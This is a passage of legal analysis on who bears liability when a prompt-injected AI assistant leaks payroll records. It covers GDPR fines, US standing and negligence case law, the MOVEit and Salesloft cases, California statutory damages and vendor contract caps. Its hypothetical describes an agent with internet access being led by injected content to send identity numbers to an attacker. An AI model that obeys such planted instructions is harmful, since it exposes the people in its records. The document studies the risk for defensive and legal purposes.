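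The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) is unusually helpful because it fines a controller and a processor for the same failings and shows how the fines were calculated. Capita plc was the controller of its employees' data, and its subsidiary Capita Pension Solutions was a processor for more than 600 pension schemes. The ICO used the group's turnover of about £2.4 billion to calculate both fines.

| Stage | Capita plc | Capita Pension Solutions |
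|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | £96.9 million (4%) | £48.4 million (2%) |
| Starting point for seriousness | £38.7 million (40% of maximum) | £31.5 million (65% of maximum) |
| After aggravating and mitigating factors | £32.9 million | £25.2 million |
| After a check on proportionality | £11.5 million | £8.8 million |
| After settlement | £8 million | £6 million |

The ICO made its largest cut, 65 per cent, at the proportionality stage. It gave several reasons, including that one corporate group would pay both fines for essentially the same facts, that Capita had admitted liability, and that the ICO has a duty to consider economic growth. The final total was 0.6 per cent of turnover, or about £2.10 for each person affected. Because the ICO has so much discretion at this one stage, a company can't predict its fine from the formula.

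The ICO's reasoning about prior warnings is directly relevant to the closed report in the payroll example. Penetration tests, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems, had found the weakness in Capita's administrator accounts three times in the eight months before the breach, and Capita had not fixed it. The ICO wrote that this "suggests that Capita plc had decided to accept the risk". It still called the infringement negligent rather than intentional, which shows that it would want stronger evidence before accusing a company of deliberate wrongdoing.

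Capita had also decided which systems to penetration test, and none of the systems in the breach met its criteria. The ICO objected to those criteria because the excluded systems held so much sensitive data. A vendor that puts prompt injection out of scope makes a decision similar to Capita's. Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach* includes among its lessons that companies should act on test findings across the whole organisation.

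The ICO rejected two other arguments. It accepted that the missing protection would have been slow and expensive to install, but thought a company of Capita's size, with that much data, should have done so anyway. It found no evidence of significant actual harm, but treated potential harm as enough for a fine. On that approach, LabMD might have fared worse in Britain than it did before the FTC's administrative judge.

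### Advanced, a software supplier fined as a processor

Advanced Computer Software Group sells software and computing services to organisations including the National Health Service (NHS). In August 2022 attackers entered its health subsidiary's systems through a customer account that lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. The breach put 79,404 people's information at risk, according to the ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025), and disrupted health services, including the NHS 111 telephone line.

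In March 2025 the ICO fined Advanced £3.07 million, about half of the £6.09 million it had first proposed. Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider* notes that Advanced was the first processor the ICO had fined. Taylor Wessing's *The ICO's first processor fine* explains that Advanced's customers were the controllers. Article 32 still gave Advanced its own security duty.

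The fine was about £39 per person, roughly 18 times the figure for Capita. The two companies' finances differed, and a disrupted health service is a serious harm in itself, so the comparison mainly shows that regulators don't set fines by multiplying a fixed sum by the number of victims.

The ICO fined Advanced, the supplier, even though the attackers came in through a customer's account. This matters for AI vendors because it suggests that blaming the customer's setup was not a complete defence. But Advanced and Capita had both left out precautions that security specialists regard as standard, so neither case shows how a regulator would treat a vendor that had taken every standard precaution and still suffered a prompt injection.

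### Italy's case against OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Italy's regulator, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from using Italians' data and opened an investigation that covered much more than the bug.

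The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.58 per cent of its turnover. Of this, €9 million was for training models without first establishing a legal basis, failing to inform people properly and lacking age checks. Another €5.68 million was for not carrying out a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered, and the remaining €320,000 related to the data breach.

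Even that small amount was for failing to notify the Garante, not for poor security. (The order's closing section cites Article 32, but its reasoning concerns Article 33.) OpenAI had reported the breach, but to a regulator that had no authority over the company at the time. The Garante considered the infringement minor because the bug was in an open-source library, OpenAI had fixed it quickly, and it had affected at most 440 Italian users.

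A court in Rome cancelled the Italian regulator's whole decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator in the country of its main European establishment. OpenAI had no such establishment when the breach occurred, but the Irish regulator recognised its Dublin subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Italian fine. The Italian regulator, the Garante, argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended before that recognition, but the Tribunale di Roma (2026) held that it should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland.

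The court did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Its rule has the advantage of clarity, since the date of a final decision is easier to establish than the date an infringement ended. *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the judgment published in *European Law Blog*, finds the reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement around product launches. A company could launch a product from abroad, then open an Irish office while a national investigation is under way. Ireland could still take up the case, but the move might delay enforcement by several years.

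### Controller, processor or neither

An AI vendor may be a controller, which makes the decisions about personal data, or a processor, which carries them out. Its role depends largely on how it supplies its product. Companies cannot choose a role by writing it into a contract, because regulators look at what each company actually does.

| How the vendor supplies the agent | Vendor's usual role | Main security duties | Highest percentage |
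|---|---|---|---|
| Runs it as a service for consumers | Controller | Articles 5, 25, 32, 33 and 34 | 4% |
| Hosts it for a business customer | Processor | Article 32, and telling the controller about breaches | 2% |
| Sells software that the customer runs | Neither | None | None |

One vendor can have more than one role. If it hosts an assistant for a business but also uses the customer's records to train its own models, it is a controller for the training. If it supports software on the customer's computers and can see personal data while doing so, it is probably a processor for that work.

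A vendor does not become a controller just because it designed the product. Under guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, a processor can choose technical details such as which software to use, as long as the controller decides the essentials, such as whose data to use and for what purpose. This is sensible for ordinary outsourcing. But when a business uses a vendor's AI agent, Article 25, the design duty behind almost all of Meta's fine, directly binds the business, which often can't change the design, rather than the vendor.

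A company that only supplies software has even fewer duties. The GDPR's preamble encourages software producers to take data protection into account, but they can't be fined for ignoring it. Customers have to compensate by choosing carefully, since Article 28 allows controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of security. This may work for a large bank that can refuse to buy, but a small payroll client is more likely to get the standard terms.

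### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO's 2026 report on agentic AI sets out early views and is not formal guidance. In it, the ICO warns that organisations may define an agent's purpose too broadly and let it use more data than the task needs. Meta's tokens, which gave more access than necessary, had the same problem. The ICO also expects agents to create new security threats.

In February 2026, the Dutch regulator warned people and organisations not to use OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, or similar experimental systems on computers that hold sensitive data. Spain's regulator published guidance that month for organisations that want to use agents. Both addressed the agent's user more than its maker, which follows from how the GDPR assigns duties to controllers and processors. People run OpenClaw themselves, so its developers may well be neither.

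A regulator can use these publications as evidence of what reasonable security requires, though they do not set the standard. In Capita's case, the ICO relied repeatedly on published guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and from Microsoft. It could do the same with the guidance on agents that British and American security agencies issued in May 2026.

### The payroll example under the GDPR

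If the 5,000 employees in the EU work for European companies that hired the payroll firm, those employers would normally be the controllers under the Board's guidance, and the payroll firm a processor. Although the employers did not choose the assistant, they would still have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning about the breach. They would almost certainly have to tell the employees too, because the attacker obtained names and national identity numbers.

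The payroll firm has a direct duty under Article 32. Its strongest defence is that it did not know about the closed report. Capita Pension Solutions was in a similar position, since it may not have known about the test results its parent had received. The ICO thought Capita Pension Solutions should have understood the security requirements anyway, because it had its own obligations. The payroll firm could see without the report that it was giving an assistant the whole file of identity numbers, access to outside documents and an open connection to the internet.

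The payroll firm could also have infringed Article 28, which requires a processor to get the controller's permission before bringing in another processor. If the vendor hosts the assistant and the firm switched it on without telling its clients, the firm broke this rule, however good the assistant's security was.

The vendor's position depends first on where the assistant runs. If the vendor hosts it, the vendor is a further processor in the chain, and Article 32 applies to it directly. The regulator would treat the closed report much as the ICO treated Capita's test results. A vendor that knew of the weakness for six months and left it open would look as if it had accepted a risk to other people's data. For a vendor with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine would be €40 million.

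The actual fine would probably be far lower. At Advanced's rate of £39 per person, the fine for 5,000 people would be less than £200,000, though a regulator would not calculate it that way. The leak is small compared with these cases, but identity numbers are sensitive and hard to change, and the prior warning would count against the vendor.

If the payroll firm runs the assistant on its own computers and the vendor never handles the data, the vendor would probably owe no fine under these articles. That would be true even with the same flaw and closed report, and even though the vendor knew most about the danger. The vendor's location can also matter, because the GDPR applies to companies without an office in the EU mainly when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The Board doesn't regard paying salaries as offering a service to employees, so an American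 vendor with no European office might fall outside the law even if it hosts the assistant.

**The model developer** has the weakest connection to the leak unless it is also the vendor. If the vendor sends payroll text to the developer's servers for each answer, the developer is probably another processor and must keep those servers secure. But it did not decide which records the assistant could open or where the assistant could send them. A regulator could ask whether the developer trained the model to resist injection and was honest about how often injection still succeeds, but would have trouble showing that the developer itself handled the data insecurely. If the vendor runs its own copy of the model, the developer never receives the records and is neither a controller nor a processor of them.

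British law would apply alongside the GDPR if the payroll firm or the vendor operated from Britain, and Capita and Advanced would then be direct precedents. The British and EU regulators could each impose a fine, because Britain is no longer part of the GDPR's one-stop shop.

### A flaw that nobody can fully remove

A vendor could argue that Article 32 refers to the state of the art, which cannot prevent every prompt injection. This is a good argument against a regulator that treats any successful injection as proof of poor security. The Court of Justice said in the Bulgarian case that the law requires appropriate rather than perfect protection.

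The state of the art is only one of the factors, and it covers more than the model. Lists of approved destinations, narrow permissions and confirmation by ordinary software are well-established techniques. Under ISO 27001, the security standard that the ICO cites in the Capita notice, organisations should consider other controls when no update is available for a weakness.

The GDPR does not excuse a company that has taken every available precaution if the risk is still high. Article 35 requires the controller to assess the risk before any use of data that is likely to be high-risk. If the controller cannot reduce the risk enough, Article 36 requires it to consult the regulator before starting, and the regulator can forbid the use. The lack of a fix may therefore become a reason not to switch the feature on, at least for that kind of data.

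One could object that companies cannot stop every employee from falling for a fraudulent email either, yet regulators do not tell them to give up email. Regulators accept some remaining risk when the activity is hard to do without and the company has limited the damage. An assistant that drafts letters from a single employee's record might well meet that standard, but the assistant in the payroll example probably would not, because it has unrestricted internet access.

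Regulators are unlikely to be much more lenient because a technology is new. OpenAI told the Garante that it was a small research organisation that had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular. The Garante replied that companies must have resources suited to what they do, and it considered the infringements more serious because the technology was innovative and spreading fast. The Rome court cancelled that decision because the wrong regulator had made it, so the reasoning is not binding, but a regulator with the authority to decide could still adopt it.

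## Compensation for people whose data leaked

Fines go to the state, so the 50,000 employees in the payroll example would have to claim compensation themselves. Americans usually do this through a class action, in which a few named plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. Most of these suits rely on negligence, since few states other than California set a fixed payment for a data breach. The GDPR gives people a right to compensation from controllers and processors.

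### Concrete injury

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The Supreme Court made standing harder to establish in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent the reports of 1,853 of them to other businesses, and only those people could recover damages for the false flag. The Court held that an injury must have a "close relationship" to a harm that courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation, and that a risk of future harm is not enough by itself for damages.

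Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Limits Article III Standing for Class Action Plaintiffs* predicted that people would probably lack standing to sue if someone may have seen their data but had not misused it. Hua (2026) notes that privacy laws often create new and amorphous injuries, which makes these laws a poor fit for the standing test.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether people can sue over stolen data that nobody has yet misused. In *Baysal v. Midvale Indemnity* (2023), an insurer's online quote form filled in people's driver's licence numbers for anyone who typed in their names and addresses. The Seventh Circuit, in Chicago, found no concrete injury, partly because a licence number is not embarrassing. Like the leak in the payroll example, this one came from a product feature, though the data was less dangerous. That year the Second Circuit, in New York, let a former employee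 sue after a hacker reached her social security number (*Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan*).

In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company* (2025), the Fourth Circuit also favoured plaintiffs. Hackers had taken nearly 3 million driver's licence numbers from an insurer, and two of the four named plaintiffs had found theirs on the dark web. The court gave those two standing because their harm resembled the public disclosure of private information, which courts have long recognised as a harm. Public Citizen's *Fourth Circuit Finds Dark Web Disclosure is Sufficient Injury for Standing* explains that the court compared the harms and did not require the plaintiffs' claim to match every element of a public disclosure claim. Lawfare describes the decision as a break with other appeals courts. The Supreme Court could have resolved the disagreement, but it dismissed the case in May 2026 after the parties reached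 a deal, according to Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026).

If the attacker in the payroll example sold or posted the file, most federal courts would probably accept that the employees had suffered an injury. If the attacker kept it, the result could depend on where the employees sued. A security researcher's demonstration with test data would give nobody standing to sue, and most known agent leaks are demonstrations.

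State courts do not have to apply the federal standing rule, and some let more people sue. Defendants can usually move a large class action from state to federal court, but a federal court that finds no standing has to send the case back. A vendor that wins the standing argument may therefore still have to defend the case in state court.

### Tracing a loss to one leak

Even someone who has clearly suffered fraud may be unable to show where the thief got the data. In 2019 criminals attacked a hospital in Puerto Rico and allegedly reached the records of 522,493 patients. One patient later found that somebody had opened a mobile phone account in her name. In June 2026 the First Circuit accepted that this was an injury but upheld the dismissal of her case because she had not plausibly linked it to the hospital.

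Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) gives the court's three reasons for finding that the patient lacked standing. She did not say when the fraudulent phone account was opened, which may have been as long as four years after the breach. She did not allege that she had been careful with her own information. She also alleged no facts showing that the stolen records contained the information needed to open a phone account.

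A Maryland judge dismissed a similar case against Healthcare Interactive, a health technology company, in August 2026. Mealey's *Data Breach Claims Dismissed For Failure To Show Injury, Traceability* (2026) reports that six of the 17 named plaintiffs described specific harms, but none of them tied those harms closely enough to the breach or to data the company held. The judge left the plaintiffs free to try again. Even if a court finds standing, it can still dismiss a negligence claim if the plaintiffs don't adequately plead causation. A Michigan court recently dismissed a case on that ground.

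The payroll employees could meet the First Circuit's demands more easily than the hospital patient. A thief can use a name and social security number to file a false tax return, and a burst of such returns soon after the leak would be good evidence that the leak caused them. But many Americans' numbers were already in criminal hands. A defendant would point to earlier breaches, including the 2017 breach at the credit reporting company Equifax, which exposed the data of about 147 million people. Repeated leaks of the same number make it harder to hold any one company liable for its misuse.

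### A vendor's duty to people who are not its customers

A negligence claim also requires a duty of care. Courts fairly readily find one when an employer has collected its own workers' data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves took the names, social security numbers and bank details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of the data to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer that stores such data on computers connected to the internet must take reasonable care to protect it. In *Department of Labor v. McConnell* (2019), however, Georgia's Supreme Court found no general duty to protect personal information, although a federal appeals court later allowed an employee in Georgia to sue a former employer over a foreseeable attack.

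The vendor in the payroll example never employed these people or asked for their data. It would argue that its duties are to the payroll firm, which chose the assistant and decided what it could read. If a software company owed a duty to every person in every customer's files, one flaw could expose it to claims from tens of millions of people it had never dealt with. A small vendor could not insure against that, and might not sell the product.

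However, the employees had no say in choosing the assistant, and the vendor knows that payroll records contain other people's identity numbers. The lack of a contract is a reason to doubt that the parties agreed on who bears the loss, but it hardly makes the harm less foreseeable.

Two federal courts have allowed claims of this kind to proceed. Accellion sold a product for transferring large files, and hackers used flaws in it to reach the data of its customers' customers. In October 2024 a federal court in California refused to dismiss consumers' negligence claim, finding it plausible that Accellion owed them a duty of care, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed Consumers Duty of Care* (2024). The second case is much larger and concerns MOVEit, a competing product.

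### The MOVEit litigation

In May 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a product sold by Progress Software, and took personal data from many of the organisations that used it. Many of the people whose data was stolen had never heard of Progress. Victims sued Progress and more than 100 of these organisations. The lawsuits went to a single federal judge in Massachusetts, Allison Burroughs, who selected a few representative claims to decide first.

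In December 2024 Burroughs refused to end the litigation. In the summer of 2025 she narrowed it but let negligence claims go ahead against Progress and four groups of companies that had used MOVEit, according to Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. Hagens Berman, which represents plaintiffs in the case, reports in *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) that she found it plausible that the direct users had also failed to take reasonable care. A court that took the same view of the payroll example would let the employees sue both the vendor and the payroll firm.

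Burroughs dismissed more claims in January 2026, and by June she had thrown out 23 of the 33 representative claims in whole or in part, according to a stock market filing by Progress Software. The two sides were due to argue from August into the last quarter of 2026 over whether the case can continue as a class action. Progress did not expect the litigation to end before mid-2027, four years after the attack.

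Progress says the data came from "customer-controlled" systems, which makes MOVEit a useful precedent for a vendor whose customers run its agent themselves. Under the GDPR, such a vendor may be neither controller nor processor and so have no security duty, but it could owe a duty to strangers under American negligence law if Burroughs's approach survives.

The MOVEit flaw was a form of SQL injection, an old database fault that programmers know how to prevent, so the plaintiffs can argue that Progress left out a standard precaution. Prompt injection has no such fix, so the payroll employees would have to rely on the missing limits on where the assistant could send data. But the payroll vendor had known of its flaw for six months, whereas criminals exploited the MOVEit flaw before Progress had a patch for it.

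### The rule against recovering purely financial loss

Under the economic loss rule, many states bar negligence claims for financial loss alone, without injury to a person or damage to property. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), where local businesses lost trade after a gas leak forced thousands of residents to leave. The court denied the businesses recovery, partly because it would have been hard to say where the liability should stop.

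Defendants routinely raise this rule because the costs of a data breach, such as credit monitoring and unauthorised bank charges, are mostly financial. Plaintiffs reply that they also lost time and privacy. This argument succeeded in *Bass v. Facebook* (2019), a case about the "View As" breach for which Ireland later fined Meta. A federal judge in California accepted that the hours a user had spent dealing with the breach were not a purely financial loss. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court went further and held that the rule did not apply, because the employer's duty existed independently of any contract.

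The rule has two justifications. The first is that people should protect themselves from financial loss by contract. This favours the payroll employees over the AI vendor, because they had no opportunity to make a contract with it. The second is the fear of unlimited liability, which favours the vendor, especially when thousands of organisations use the same assistant. A court might address that fear by limiting the duty to people whose records the vendor knew its product would handle. That would cover the employees in a payroll file, but perhaps not everyone an office worker has ever mentioned in an email.

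### Suits over stolen tokens

The closest thing to a lawsuit over an AI agent that leaked data concerns Drift, a chat agent that the software company Salesloft sells to other businesses. Drift used access tokens to connect to its customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and customer records. Attackers stole these tokens and used them between 8 and 18 August 2025 to enter customers' Salesforce accounts and search for more passwords and keys, according to Daily Security Review's *Salesloft Breach Exposes OAuth Tokens Used in Salesforce Data-Theft Campaign*.

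The attackers stole tokens held by Drift rather than manipulating its AI agent, and its language model played no part in the theft. Stealing the same tokens from an ordinary program would have been just as useful to them. The legal issue is how well Salesloft guarded the tokens, which courts can judge by familiar standards. Salesloft could also cancel stolen tokens, but a vendor has no similar way to remove a model's tendency to follow instructions.

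The suits are still relevant because they involve the same chain of companies. In October 2025 plaintiffs filed a proposed class action in Georgia against Salesloft and another software company, AppFolio (Caulder, 2025, *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach*). A separate case in the Northern District of California, *In Re Salesforce Customers Security Incident Litigation*, is against Salesforce. In May 2026 Salesforce asked the judge to dismiss it, and the court scheduled a hearing for 29 October. Salesforce is further from the fault than Salesloft, so a decision against it would help people suing a model developer or another company similarly removed from the fault.

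By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have sued for compensation over a leak caused by a prompt-injected agent. The nonprofit LASST has sued OpenAI over agents that broke into another company, but it seeks a court order, not damages. The lack of claims may be partly because such leaks are hard to detect, so victims don't know about them.

### Class actions and what people receive

Few lawyers would take a case for one employee who lost a few hundred dollars, so the claim usually depends on whether a judge certifies a class. The judge has to find, among other things, that the issues the members share outweigh the differences between them. Under *TransUnion*, every member who receives damages must also have standing.

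Both conditions have defeated or narrowed data breach cases. In the Facebook case, the judge let users sue as a class for better security but not for damages, and the eventual settlement paid them nothing for their losses. In 2024 a judge in South Carolina refused to certify a class against Blackbaud, which supplies fundraising software to charities, because the plaintiffs had no workable way to establish whose data was in the files of some 13,000 Blackbaud customers.

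The payroll employees would be better placed to bring a class action, because the stolen file lists them and contains the same kinds of data about each. A leak of assorted emails and documents, as in the EchoLeak demonstration, would be much harder to litigate as a class. The employees also have no contract with the vendor, so they are unlikely to have waived their right to bring a class action. Members of Marriott's loyalty scheme had waived that right, and in 2025 an appeals court threw out their class for that reason.

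Most certified or promising cases settle. The table divides each settlement fund by the number of people it covers.

| Settlement | People covered | Fund | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax (2017 breach) | 147 million | $380.5 million | $2.59 |
| Mortgage company in Utah case (2023 breach) | 285,000 | $1.995 million | $7.00 |
| Bank of America and EY (MOVEit) | 198,000 | $2.5 million | $12.63 |

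These averages do not subtract lawyers' fees. Equifax agreed to add up to $125 million if necessary, and people with documented losses could claim as much as $20,000. Those who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for this, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. Far more applied, and many reported receiving about $5.

The Utah settlement was still awaiting preliminary approval in August 2026, more than three years after the breach, according to Orrick (2026). The Bank of America deal offers $100 to people who don't claim for specific losses, according to Law360's *BofA, EY Strike $2.5M Deal To Settle MOVEit Breach Claims* (2026). The $2.5 million fund could pay $100 to at most 25,000 people, or about one in eight, so the parties seem to expect that the great majority won't claim anything.

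Companies that used MOVEit, or whose suppliers did, have paid for most of the settlements so far. Six settlements that Law360 lists between August 2024 and April 2026 total about $31 million, and Progress, the vendor whose product had the flaw, is not paying for any of them. Progress may also have to pay if the class action against it succeeds.

### California's fixed damages

The California Consumer Privacy Act avoids several of these problems by giving people $107 to $799 each per incident without proof of financial loss, or their actual losses if those are higher. The range was originally $100 to $750. California's privacy agency adjusts it for inflation every other January, and the current amounts took effect in January 2025.

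For the 10,000 Californians in the payroll example, damages would total $1 million to $7.5 million under the original amounts and $1.07 million to $7.99 million under the current ones. Even the current minimum, $107 per person, is about 41 times the Equifax average. Plaintiffs rarely get the full amount in a settlement, but the statute improves their bargaining position. When T-Mobile settled over a 2021 breach, it offered $100 to Californians without documented losses and $25 to people elsewhere.

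The law covers only certain data, such as a name together with a social security number, driver's licence number or medical information, or an email address with its password. Most of what an inbox contains is not covered, so an agent could leak a company's entire correspondence without entitling anyone to a fixed sum, unless the messages included covered data.

Encrypted data does not count either, but this exception would be of little use to the payroll firm. An assistant has to read records in plain form to answer questions about them, so it would send them out in plain form too, even if the firm had encrypted its storage.

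A plaintiff must also show that the theft or disclosure resulted from the business's failure to maintain reasonable security. Before claiming the fixed sum, the plaintiff must give the business 30 days' written notice. If the business cures the violation within that time and confirms this in writing, it does not owe the fixed sum. Voters tightened this rule in 2020, and improving security after a breach no longer counts as curing it. The payroll firm could hardly retrieve 50,000 identity numbers from a criminal, so the chance to cure would probably help it little.

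The biggest uncertainty is who has to pay. The duty falls on a "business", which decides why and how to use personal information and meets one of three size tests, such as annual revenue above $26.625 million. In the payroll example, the larger employers fit that definition best. The payroll firm handles the records on their behalf, so it would normally be a service provider. Some courts have let plaintiffs sue a supplier that also qualified as a business. A federal judge allowed such a claim against Blackbaud in 2021, but the class action later failed.

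The Californians' claim against the vendor is less direct. If the vendor used the payroll records for its own purposes, such as improving its models, it would look more like a business. If it only supplied the software, they would probably have to sue it for negligence, which has no fixed sum of damages.

### Compensation under the GDPR

Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers damage from an infringement a right to compensation, including for distress and other non-financial harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the person must show some damage and a causal link to the infringement, but that the damage does not have to be serious.

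The leading case on hacking is C-340/21, which arose from the attack on Bulgaria's tax agency. A woman claimed about €510 because she feared that criminals would use her data to blackmail or attack her. The Court held that the controller must prove its security was adequate, and that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the national court finds the fear well founded. It also held that a controller does not escape liability merely because a criminal caused the harm, but must prove that it was in no way responsible.

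The Court set a limit a month later in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024). An electronics shop had given a customer's paperwork to the wrong person and got it back within half an hour, apparently unread. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse in such a case does not justify compensation. The payroll employees have a much stronger claim, since an attacker deliberately took their identity numbers and still has them.

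Germany's Federal Court of Justice made claims easier still in November 2024. Strangers had used Facebook's tool for finding friends to match large numbers of invented phone numbers with real profiles, and later published data on about 533 million users. The court held that losing control of one's data is damage in itself, even for someone who cannot prove misuse or any particular fear. It suggested that about €100 could be appropriate. The tool had worked as Facebook designed it, so the ruling is a good precedent for people harmed by a feature that a vendor describes as intended behaviour.

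The Court of Justice has ruled similarly. In an October 2024 case about Bulgaria's company register, it accepted that even a brief loss of control over personal data can justify compensation if the person proves real damage, however slight. In *Quirin Privatbank* (September 2025), a bank employee had sent a job applicant's salary discussions to an outsider. The Court held that feelings such as annoyance and fear can count as damage, again if the person proves them. It also confirmed that the seriousness of the company's fault does not affect the amount of compensation, because Article 82 exists to compensate people and not to punish.

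At €100 each, the 5,000 employees in the EU would receive €500,000, more than the fine the Advanced case suggests. Identity numbers are harder to change than phone numbers, so a court might award more. But the total assumes that everyone claims, and most people do not go to court over €100. EU countries also differ in how easily people can sue together.

Britain is stricter about group claims. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court refused to let one man claim a uniform sum for about 4 million iPhone users without proof of individual damage, though it was applying an older statute. In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), a pension administrator had posted police officers' statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal held that the officers could in principle be compensated for a well-founded fear of misuse, without having to prove that a stranger had opened the envelopes.

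### Who would pay in the payroll example

| Route | Employers | Payroll firm | Vendor | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence | Possible, if they chose or supervised the firm carelessly | Likely in most states | Possible, if courts follow Accellion and MOVEit | Unlikely |
| California's fixed damages | Yes, if large enough and their security was inadequate | Disputed | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
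| GDPR Article 82 | Yes, unless they prove they were not responsible | Yes, if it breached its own duties | Only if it handled the data | Only if it handled the data |

The statutes most directly support claims against the employers, who knew least about the assistant. Under Article 82, a court can order any responsible company in the chain to compensate an employee in full, and that company can then recover a share from the others. Article 82 does not cover a vendor whose software runs entirely on the payroll firm's computers, so the EU employees would need another basis for suing it, such as strict product liability.

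In the United States, negligence is therefore the employees' main claim against the vendor, and the closed report is their best evidence. Their lawyers could demand the report, the vendor's internal discussion of it and any similar reports the vendor had closed. The vendor's reply to the researcher would normally be admissible against it as its own statement, and would help show that the danger was foreseeable. In California, AB 316 would stop the vendor from arguing in its defense that the assistant had acted autonomously.

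The reply could also affect what the jury hears about later repairs. Under the federal rules of evidence, plaintiffs generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. They can use it if the defendant disputes that the repair was feasible. Suppose the vendor had closed the report as "infeasible", then restricted where the assistant could send data within a week of the leak. If the vendor repeated that claim at trial, the employees could show the jury how quickly it had made the change.

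Whether the reply would increase the award depends on the legal basis of the claim. A California court setting the fixed sum between $107 and $799 has to consider how wilful the misconduct was, but the vendor's knowledge is weak evidence that an employer or payroll firm that never saw the report acted wilfully. In a California negligence case, the employees could seek punitive damages from the vendor if they had clear and convincing evidence that it consciously disregarded their rights. They would have to show that a senior manager took part in the decision or approved it. A junior analyst's reply would not be enough, but a policy of rejecting all such reports, approved by the head of security, might be. Under Article 82, the reply would not change the amount.

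## Contracts and insurance between vendor and customer

A court or regulator decides which company has to pay first. That company's contracts determine whether it can recover the money from another company, and insurance may cover some of the rest. In the payroll example, the employers have a contract with the payroll firm, the payroll firm has one with the vendor, and the vendor may have one with a model developer. The parties negotiate each contract separately, so the payroll firm may have promised the employers much more than the vendor promised the payroll firm. None of these contracts limits what the employees can claim.

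### What the standard terms cover

*Agentic AI* (February 2026), advice to businesses from the law firm Clifford Chance, argues that customers usually bear the risk of what an agent does. Suppliers typically sell software "as is", disclaiming any warranty that it is accurate, reliable or fit for the customer's purpose, so a customer may struggle to show that the supplier broke any promise. Even if the supplier did break one, the contract often excludes lost profits, lost data and "consequential" losses, which follow less directly from the breach of contract. It usually caps liability for other losses at the fees the customer has paid.

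An indemnity is a promise to cover another company's losses, usually from a third party's claim. Suppliers' standard indemnities are narrow and mostly concern intellectual property, according to Clifford Chance. They might help the payroll firm if a copyright holder sued it for infringement, but not if 50,000 employees sued it over a leak.

Anthropic's terms for individual users explicitly mention agents' actions. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a clause that tells users not to rely on "any Outputs or Actions" without "independently confirming their accuracy". This is sensible advice for answers, but it is hard to follow when the agent has already sent an email. According to ConductAtlas's summary, the terms also make users responsible for the consequences of Claude's actions.

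The payroll firm would buy on business terms. Microsoft's standard customer agreement has long limited its liability for a subscription to what the customer paid in the 12 months before the incident. The agreement lifts that limit for breaches of confidentiality, but not if the breach concerns customer data, so the limit would still apply to a leak of payroll records.

European law also requires a data processing agreement when a processor handles personal data for a controller. In it, the processor must promise appropriate security and help with breaches, among other things. But the GDPR does not set what one company must pay the other for breaking the agreement, and vendors often apply the main contract's liability cap to these claims.

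A confidentiality clause may not settle who is liable when an agent leaks customer data. Anthropic's terms for schools treat a customer's content as confidential information that Anthropic must protect as it does its own. If an agent sent that content to an attacker, Anthropic and the customer would probably argue over whether Anthropic had disclosed it or the customer had, through an agent it was operating.

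### The payroll firm's $10 million loss

Suppose the leak costs the payroll firm $10 million. Of this, $7 million goes on investigating the breach, notifying people and settling claims, and $3 million is lost business. The firm pays the vendor $600,000 a year, and their contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. If $L$ is the total loss, $X$ the part that the contract excludes and $C$ the cap, the payroll firm is left with

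$$L - \min(L - X,\; C)$$

The table shows how much depends on the wording.

| Contract term | Vendor pays | Payroll firm is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | $0.6 million | $9.4 million |
| Separate data breach cap of five years' fees | $3 million | $7 million |
| Separate data breach cap of $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| No cap for data breaches, but lost business excluded | $7 million | $3 million |
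| No cap and no exclusions for data breaches | $10 million | Nothing |

These figures hold only if the payroll firm can prove the vendor broke the contract. If the "as is" clause defeats its claim, the firm bears the full $10 million. The least it can bear under the ordinary cap is $9.4 million, unless a court sets the cap aside.

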